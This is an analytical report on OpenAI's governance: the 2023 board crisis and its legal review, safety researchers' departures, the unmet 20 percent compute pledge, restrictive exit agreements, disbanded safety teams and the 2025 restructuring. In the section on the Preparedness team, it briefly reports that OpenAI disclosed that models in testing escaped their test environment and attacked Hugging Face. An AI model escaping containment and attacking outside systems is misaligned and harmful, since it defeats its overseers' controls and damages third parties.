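Altman testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He criticized how the directors had removed him and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. He told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

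OpenAI relies mainly on the independent review. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee it, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale found that the directors removed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

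However, WilmerHale concluded that the former directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their November 17 statement accurately described their reasons. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means only that the directors did not have to fire him. They could still have had good reasons to do so. The finding about the November 17 statement confirms that the directors gave their real reasons, but it does not show that those reasons were sound. OpenAI did not say in the summary whether Altman had misled the board, which was the central question.

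WilmerHale's finding about safety is also narrower than it may seem. Taylor and Summers later cited it as a rejection of the idea that any AI safety concern had made Altman's removal necessary. But a director could think OpenAI's current products were safe and still object to receiving false information about how the company checked them. The finding is compatible with Toner's account if the directors were worried about their ability to oversee safety rather than about a particular product.

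OpenAI never published the evidence, the interviews or a full report, and it did not describe the "additional issues" that WilmerHale had identified. A full report may not exist. The review did not produce a written one, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation summarized by Tech Brew, although OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report. Companies often keep such reviews private to protect witnesses and legal advice. But OpenAI had promised the review partly so that everyone could be confident in its stability, and outsiders had to rely on the new board's description of what the lawyers found.

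Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the dismissal, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. But they had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and concluding that he should go would have reopened the crisis. They reported that Altman had been highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. That is relevant evidence about how he treated the new board, though a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has good reason to be careful with the new directors.

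### Why the dismissal did not last

The directors could remove Altman by a vote, but to keep him out they also needed people to continue building and selling OpenAI's models, and enough computing power for that work.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many held stakes in the for-profit company, and The Wall Street Journal had reported in September 2023 that OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Those stakes would be worth much less if the company were in turmoil. They may also have admired Altman or resented a decision that nobody had explained to them, and it is impossible to tell how much each motive mattered. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning, especially once most colleagues have signed.

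Microsoft's offer made the threat to resign believable. OpenAI ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centers, and much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment was in computing resources, as the journalist Karen Hao and her interviewer discussed in Hendrix (2023), *The Saga at OpenAI*. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology. Employees who moved to Microsoft could expect a salary, enough chips and some right to keep using their earlier work. Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary to hire them, The American Bazaar reported from the trial.

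The offer also weakened the argument that OpenAI's destruction could serve its mission. If the staff had scattered to many employers, the work might have slowed, which a director who thought OpenAI was dangerous could have seen as an improvement. But at Microsoft they would have continued the same work together, at an ordinary company whose directors had no duty to humanity. The nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with few employees. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

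Nadella testified that he wanted to help the board regain control of its employees, and that a mass departure would have been bad for both companies. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft may therefore have made the offer to protect its investment, without planning to overturn the board's decision. The offer still gave OpenAI's staff an alternative to accepting that decision.

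Microsoft could influence who ran OpenAI without a formal vote. Its approval rights from 2019 covered mergers and changes of structure but reportedly not the dismissal of a chief executive. Microsoft could therefore have blocked a merger with Anthropic, so the board had more legal freedom to fire Altman than to merge with a rival it might have considered more careful.

OpenAI's founders had planned for opposition from investors and protected the board against it, but they could not make engineers keep working for a board they disagreed with. Any company's directors can face a staff revolt. The problem is worse for a nonprofit board that is supposed to restrain a business, because the decisions it exists to make are the ones most likely to cost employees and investors money.

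### Did the board fail by explaining too little?

Another explanation is that the board had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. On November 22, after the deal for Altman's return, Hao told Hendrix that outsiders still had "absolutely no idea" why the board had fired Altman.

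The directors could have prepared much better by speaking to the people named in Sutskever's memo, hiring a law firm to investigate before they voted, and having at least one serious example of the conduct that concerned them ready to give employees on the first day. For a year, Sutskever had thought about removing Altman, yet neither he nor the other directors seem to have planned how to persuade the staff. A documented finding that the chief executive had misled the board about safety reviews would have been harder to dismiss than a general statement about his candor.

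The directors who fired Altman had some reasons for secrecy. They feared he would block the firing if he heard of it, and his quick return suggests the fear was reasonable. Publishing the details might also have exposed Murati, their new interim chief executive, who had supplied much of the evidence.

Murati and Sutskever are also the best evidence that an explanation might not have been enough. They knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, and both still supported his return within days. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company from being destroyed, not because he had stopped believing what he wrote. If Sutskever, who wrote the memo, would not hold out against a mass departure, a summary of it probably would not have persuaded hundreds of other employees to do so.

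However, Murati and Sutskever changed sides after the revolt had begun. If the board had explained Altman's firing convincingly on Friday, the revolt might have stayed small, and neither of them would have faced the same choice. The poor explanation probably did a lot to turn the staff against the board. After that, OpenAI's dependence on its staff and on Microsoft made it hard for the directors to recover.

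The board did win some concessions. Altman gave up his board seat for almost four months, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and OpenAI agreed to the review. The nonprofit also kept its legal control. The crisis tested only the most drastic use of that control, firing a popular chief executive. The board might have been able to delay a model or demand an outside safety audit without provoking a revolt.

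### Who took the blame

At first, much of the criticism fell on the directors. *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, found "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair and noted that the three departing directors were known for their concerns about AI's negative effects. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' commitment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risks. Khosla had a financial interest in OpenAI, but many people with no stake in it also took the crisis as a warning about putting safety advocates in charge of a company.

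The directors later said they had dismissed Sam Altman mainly for dishonesty, but they said so little at the time that readers could easily assume they had panicked about the technology. That was partly a misunderstanding, although OpenAI really was divided. Hao told Hendrix that ChatGPT's success had split the company between people who wanted to release more products and people who feared catastrophe, and that the dismissal followed from a clash between their leaders.

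Some of the speculation may have helped OpenAI. Hendrix suspected that talk of a secret breakthrough was a "marketing boost", because it made the company's products seem powerful and frightening. There is little sign that the crisis drove customers away.

The March 2024 review reinforced the view that the old board was at fault. Fortune's report, Gerut (2024), *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, opened with the board's attempt "to close the door on a tumultuous chapter" and emphasized that the former directors had not realized they would destabilize the company. That was accurate, but the report covered the directors' mistakes more than whether Altman had misled the board.

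In May 2024 Hetzner still called Toner one of the "ringleaders" of a "coup", though she had been a director using a power that WilmerHale agreed she had. He thought readers could have dismissed her accusations as resentment if she had been the only one making them. But by then Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had also resigned and publicly criticized the company.

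## What did the departures after the crisis reveal?

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, the same month that Toner gave her first long account of Altman's dismissal. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed in July 2023 to work on controlling AI more capable than people. Several colleagues left around the same time. Toner could describe only what she had seen as a director, but these employees knew how OpenAI allocated its computing power and what it asked departing staff to sign.

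### The promise of 20 percent

When OpenAI announced the team, it wrote that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. It admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and use it, with vast amounts of computing power, to work on the problem. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

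Compute was a good thing to promise because safety researchers at an AI company compete for chips with the people who build its products. Setting aside a fifth of the supply would have been a real sacrifice.

OpenAI never gave the team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised, according to six people familiar with the team's work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). They said the team received far less, under a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

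Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI. On their account, the power struggle weakened the promise because the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI was already failing to keep the promise in the summer of 2023, when officials were accepting the company's voluntary commitments.

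The sources were anonymous, and some may have been disappointed members of the team. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In April 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. It is unclear what total that percentage refers to. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled since July 2023, for example, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would be 2 to 4 percent of the old one, still far below 20 percent.

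### Why outsiders could not check the promise

OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much compute it had secured, so nobody outside the company could work out what a fifth of it was. It gave no yearly schedule and named no auditor. One of Kahn's sources said even the team did not know what the promise meant. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

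These readings lead to very different conclusions about May 2024, ten months into the four years. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute and had to provide 20 of them for the work by July 2027. At an even pace, it should have provided about 4 units by May 2024. If it could leave most of the compute until the last year, it could have provided only 1 or 2 units and still claimed to be on schedule.

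The wording also gave OpenAI more flexibility. "Secured to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023, so the promised compute would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence, not just to the Superalignment team, and it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted. That would be a fair reading, but an outsider would have needed the company's internal accounts to check that claim.

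### "Shiny products"

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike then wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind". OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Less than ten days later, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the board, Fortune (2024) reported. In the post announcing the committee, OpenAI also said it was training its next frontier model.

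Kahn reported that Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as its models became more consequential. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Researchers disagree about this, and someone who cares a great deal about safety can believe that work on real systems teaches more than theory. But their emphasis is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement ten months earlier that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". The Superalignment team's plan also included a good deal of experimental work on existing models.

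The resignations changed how some journalists wrote about OpenAI. Goldman (2024), a Fortune reporter, wrote that the company's unity during the November revolt now looked "like a distant memory".

### The exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported why so few former employees had spoken before. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, "which is likely worth millions of dollars" (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

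Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned. Many companies offer departing staff extra money for promising not to criticize the company, and those who decline are no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity from those who declined. Piper later reported that in two cases the company had given people only seven days to decide whether to sign.

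Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He has said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Very few people would give up that much to be free to criticize a former employer, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was correct.

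Altman apologized the day after Piper's article appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Piper then published company documents that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, but it does not prove that he knew how OpenAI used that power, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

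OpenAI then told Vox that it was contacting former employees to release them from their promise not to criticize the company and to assure them that it would not cancel their equity. The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee.

### How the agreements delayed bad news

OpenAI apparently never carried out its threat, but the threat could still work, because departing employees couldn't know the company wouldn't act on it. Even the people who described the compute shortage to Kahn asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or equity.

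The ban on mentioning the agreement probably did as much harm as the ban on criticism. If outsiders had known that former employees were under contract to stay quiet, they could have discounted the silence. Without knowing this, a journalist or legislator who noticed in 2023 that few former employees had criticized OpenAI could reasonably have been reassured that most had no complaints, though the silence was hardly evidence of that.

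The terms also affected which critics the public heard. People with little equity or unusually strong convictions had the most freedom to speak. Colleagues who had milder doubts and needed the money had good reason to sign, so the few who spoke could seem more isolated than they were.

No one can say how much criticism the agreements suppressed. Some departing employees had none to make, and others would have kept quiet anyway out of loyalty or concern for their careers. Former employees became more vocal after OpenAI released them from the agreements, but OpenAI had also just disbanded its Superalignment team, which gave them more to talk about.

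### A letter and some questions from senators

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

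The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, if OpenAI had quietly given the Superalignment team a tenth of what it pledged, an employee who disclosed this would probably not have been reporting a crime. Companies have good reasons to keep some technical secrets, and employees may misjudge which disclosures are safe. The signers tried to allow for this by asking for protected internal channels first.

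In July, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honor the 20 percent commitment and stop enforcing agreements that kept employees from raising concerns. Members of the committees that heard OpenAI's witnesses in 2018 and 2019 had asked nothing so specific about the company's own promises. The senators could ask these questions largely because former employees and a few reporters had supplied the details.

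Altman answered publicly in early August that OpenAI was committed to giating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as OpenAI's pledge from July 2023, but that pledge had been for work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI had described that work as an addition to its existing safety work on ChatGPT and other current models. Under Altman's new wording, the existing work could count toward the 20 percent, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has to spend heavily on product safety in any case.

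### How many people left?

Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) in August 2024 that, by his estimate, OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and at least seven other researchers. Kokotajlo thought people had been "individually giving up" rather than staging a coordinated walkout.

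This is one former employee's count, made four months after he left, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, so it probably made up most of his 30. It is unclear how many other employees left OpenAI in the same period, or how many new safety researchers it hired. Still, nearly half of a small group of specialists is a lot to lose within months, even for a fast-growing company.

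Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", and considered rigorous debate crucial.

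Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought worries about AI destroying humanity were overblown and that AGI was decades away. If they were right, the departures mattered less. But OpenAI could not easily make that argument, since it had written in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, also left in October 2024. He announced that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and distributing its staff among other teams. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic researchers went to OpenAI's new chief economist, but that Brundage did not say where the others would go. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and later added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He explained that he was judging their current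 readiness, not predicting whether they would be ready in time.

### Declarations, files and a magazine investigation

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting Musk's challenge to the company's restructuring. They argued that the nonprofit's control had been central to OpenAI's mission and had helped it recruit people who might have worked elsewhere.

Todor Markov, one of the researchers on Goldman's list of departures, wrote in his own declaration that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" while the Charter did nothing to check the company's growth. Markov was well placed to describe how the Charter affected recruits and whether staff consulted it, but he had less insight into what OpenAI's leaders intended when they wrote it.

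In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of material drawn from lawsuits, press reports, social media posts and open letters. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material was already public. OpenAI's representatives did not respond to her.

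A collection like this is useful to an official or a journalist who has not followed OpenAI for years, because it puts scattered reports in one place. It can also make the evidence seem more extensive than it is. For example, Nolan repeated the finding about the missing compute in a March 2025 article, relying on the same six people who had spoken to her colleague Kahn. A reader who saw the claim in both articles and in a collection might count it three times.

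The New Yorker investigation did add new evidence, from Sutskever's memos on Altman and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei kept before he left to co-found Anthropic. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the investigation on April 6, 2026, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

Tech Brew reported that Amodei's notes concern the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. Keeping that pledge workable was his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he discovered Microsoft's right to block a merger, which the documents from the Musk trial also show. His notes are new evidence that a senior OpenAI executive saw the conflict with the Charter at the time, years before the public could. Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, but he wrote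 the notes while at OpenAI, which makes them more reliable than a later recollection.

When The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety (preventing AI from wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The answer is surprising because the company had warned of human extinction less than three years earlier. But it is weak evidence about the research itself, because the representative may not have known what researchers call their work.

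Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". His remarks were vague, but they suggest that by 2026 he felt less need to sound like the people who had left.

### How far to trust people who leave

Employees who think their company neglects safety are more likely to quit than satisfied ones, so a reporter who interviews mainly former employees will hear more criticism than a fair sample of the staff would offer. People who leave may also know only their own part of the company. A researcher whose project lost its funding may blame neglect of safety when the manager thought the project was weak.

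Some of those who left also had a stake in a competitor's success. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which recruits and sells partly on its reputation for safety and benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But their choice of employer does not discredit the criticism, because a sincere critic who wanted to keep working on advanced AI would also look for a company that seemed safer.

People who stay have biases too, since they hold equity. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He was not surprised that companies concluded that their winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity.

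Safety specialists also joined OpenAI. The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead its work on catastrophic risks. In September Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though OpenAI's agreement with California required the Foundation to add a director of this kind. People who had other options and access to inside information were still willing to work with the company, which is some evidence against the bleakest accounts. They may also have joined because they thought OpenAI needed the help.

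### Did OpenAI close its safety teams?

By October 2026, critics had counted four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved in a little over two years. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its new structure, uses that figure. OpenAI disputes one of the four, and another may not have been a safety team in the usual sense.

| Team | Its work | What happened | Status |
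|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | Disbanded in May 2024; about 25 people reassigned | Confirmed |
| AGI Readiness | Studying how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Disbanded in October 2024; staff moved to other teams | Announced by its leader |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Disbanded by February 2026; seven people reassigned | Confirmed |
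| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophes | Lost its single head in July 2026; senior staff now divide the work by subject | OpenAI denies disbanding it |

OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a more technical-sounding description from OpenAI, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI confirmed to him that it had reassigned the team's members, called this a routine reorganization, and said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" but had left OpenAI by August. With only seven members, the team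 probably did more to explain the mission than to test models.

The Preparedness team mattered more, because it judged whether a new model was too dangerous to release. Its leadership was unstable from early on. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. Scandinaro held the job for about five months.

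In July 2026 OpenAI also put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

The Financial Times then reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the Financial Times report, apologized for the error and wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

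Both sides agree that senior staff now handle different risks separately, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains. They disagree largely about what to call the change, and whether a group with several leaders and no head of its own is still a team is partly a matter of definition. This evidence supports saying that OpenAI reorganized the Preparedness team, but not that it stopped assessing catastrophic risks.

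Brockman said the change was meant to integrate research, safety and model development more closely, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This can improve safety, because a separate team may write careful warnings that nobody building the model reads, and a specialist who works beside the engineers can raise a problem sooner. But that specialist may answer to a manager who wants to ship the model, and there may be nobody who sees how several moderate risks add up.

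The timing of the team's dissolution looked bad because earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card* incorrectly places the dissolution "right before" that incident. In early August, after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company itself called critical. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still delay a product, though the company did not say who had made the decision.

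Dissolving a team does not always end its research. Kokotajlo acknowledged in 2024 that some former colleagues had moved to other teams at OpenAI where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI has since given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. That sum is useful to outside researchers, but it equals less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue, which had passed an annualized $40 billion by August 2026.

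Outsiders can more easily track a safety team that has a name and its own budget. Reporters could ask in 2024 what had happened to the Superalignment team's compute because OpenAI had publicly announced the team and how much compute it would get. If the same researchers are spread across a dozen product groups, outsiders cannot easily tell whether their number is growing or shrinking. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people and how much compute it assigns each year to the risks it described in 2023.

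## How did the for-profit restructuring change OpenAI's promises?

While safety staff were leaving in 2024, OpenAI was planning a new legal structure. Since 2019 its nonprofit had controlled the business, and investors had accepted limits on their returns. OpenAI wanted to issue ordinary stock to raise more money. By the end of October 2025 it had removed the limits on returns. The nonprofit kept control, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for it, but that control was narrower than before.

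### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 settlement

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the company, hire its own staff and pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that the nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder. Because the attorneys general had influence over the business through their supervision of the nonprofit, they would have lost nearly all of that influence too.

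Musk asked a federal court to block the restructuring. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop it immediately but offered a quick trial, Fortune (2025) reported. She indicated that she might block it if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. In April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI, and that giving up control over how AGI was built would threaten that purpose.

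On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the "engagement and prompting" of the two attorneys general. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover. In February, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, which could help it fend off a bid from Musk. Such rights protect a company's current leaders as well as its mission, so the reversal does not show that OpenAI had come to agree with its critics.

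In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that the April petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain thought the revised plan was still inadequate. They pointed out that directors of the new company would have no duty to put the mission first unless OpenAI wrote one into its certificate of incorporation. The final settlement partly addressed this objection.

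California and OpenAI signed their memorandum of understanding on October 27, 2025. Delaware published nearly identical conditions the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's analysis, compares the old structure, the first plan and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
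| Nonprofit's power over the business | Managed it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the board; can block unsafe releases |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit and the agreements |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

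### Who appoints the for-profit board

Under the memorandum, the OpenAI Foundation alone can appoint the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. This power comes from a special class of stock and lasts as long as the Foundation holds that stock, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business, or let anyone else vote for directors.

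The Foundation can also remove directors. Other shareholders can too, but according to Not For Private Gain, they need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would be difficult. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. If each share carried one vote, the other shareholders would need Microsoft and more than four-fifths of the shares held by employees and other investors. The Foundation could then appoint a like-minded replacement.

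The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or weaker rights for itself. The attorney general cannot veto such a change but could use that time to prepare a challenge. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These promises are therefore much harder for OpenAI to abandon than most of those it made in 2018 and 2019.

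Their weak point is that they depend on information from OpenAI. In the memorandum, the California Department of Justice states that it relied "expressly and solely" on OpenAI's documents and representations. But senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. Nothing about these meetings is public, though, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

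### When directors must ignore profit

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But on "safety and security issues", the attorneys general required OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation.

When directors decide whether to release a new model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they are not allowed to consider the revenue OpenAI would lose by waiting. They can consider profit in most other decisions, whereas before 2025 the duty to the mission came first in everything. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the new rule did not clearly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests can also conflict with the public's.

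OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities would clearly count. It is less clear whether a contract with the Pentagon would, or a decision about how much computing power to give safety research.

It would also be hard to prove that a director had broken the rule. A director may sincerely believe that OpenAI must stay ahead of its rivals to achieve its mission, and that it needs revenue to stay ahead. That director could favor a quick release for what are in effect commercial reasons and still claim to have considered only the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore proposed that the attorneys general require important safety decisions to be recorded in writing when they are made. These records would make it harder to invent a justification later, though they would not reveal every motive.

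### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over OpenAI's models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer and is entitled to the information its directors get.

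The committee has used this power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said there had been no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This is better evidence than an unused written power. But Kolter is describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A delay of a few days to finish tests would be much weaker evidence than a refusal to release a profitable model.

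The exact limits of the committee's authority are not public either. The memorandum gives it "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates this right or the 2024 board resolution that defined the committee's role.

Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 no public evidence showed that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation does not need to conduct itself, but his answer is still odd because the Foundation's main remaining power over the business concerns safety.

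The memorandum obliges the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the employees and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further than the text when it argues that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. If the committee lacks help, the Foundation has a strong right to demand it, but almost all the people who would make that demand also run the company that would have to meet it.

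### What replaced the profit cap

Investors' returns are no longer capped. According to OpenAI, shareholders in OpenAI Group now own conventional stock whose value rises with the company's. The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps and received its 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

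Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends mainly on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had allowed other investors and employees a total of $1 trillion, and the nonprofit also held the 2 percent stake that Reuters reported in 2023. If the business paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion under the old terms, compared with $130 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new ones. In this example, ignoring the warrant, the old terms become better once payouts pass roughly $1.35 trillion.

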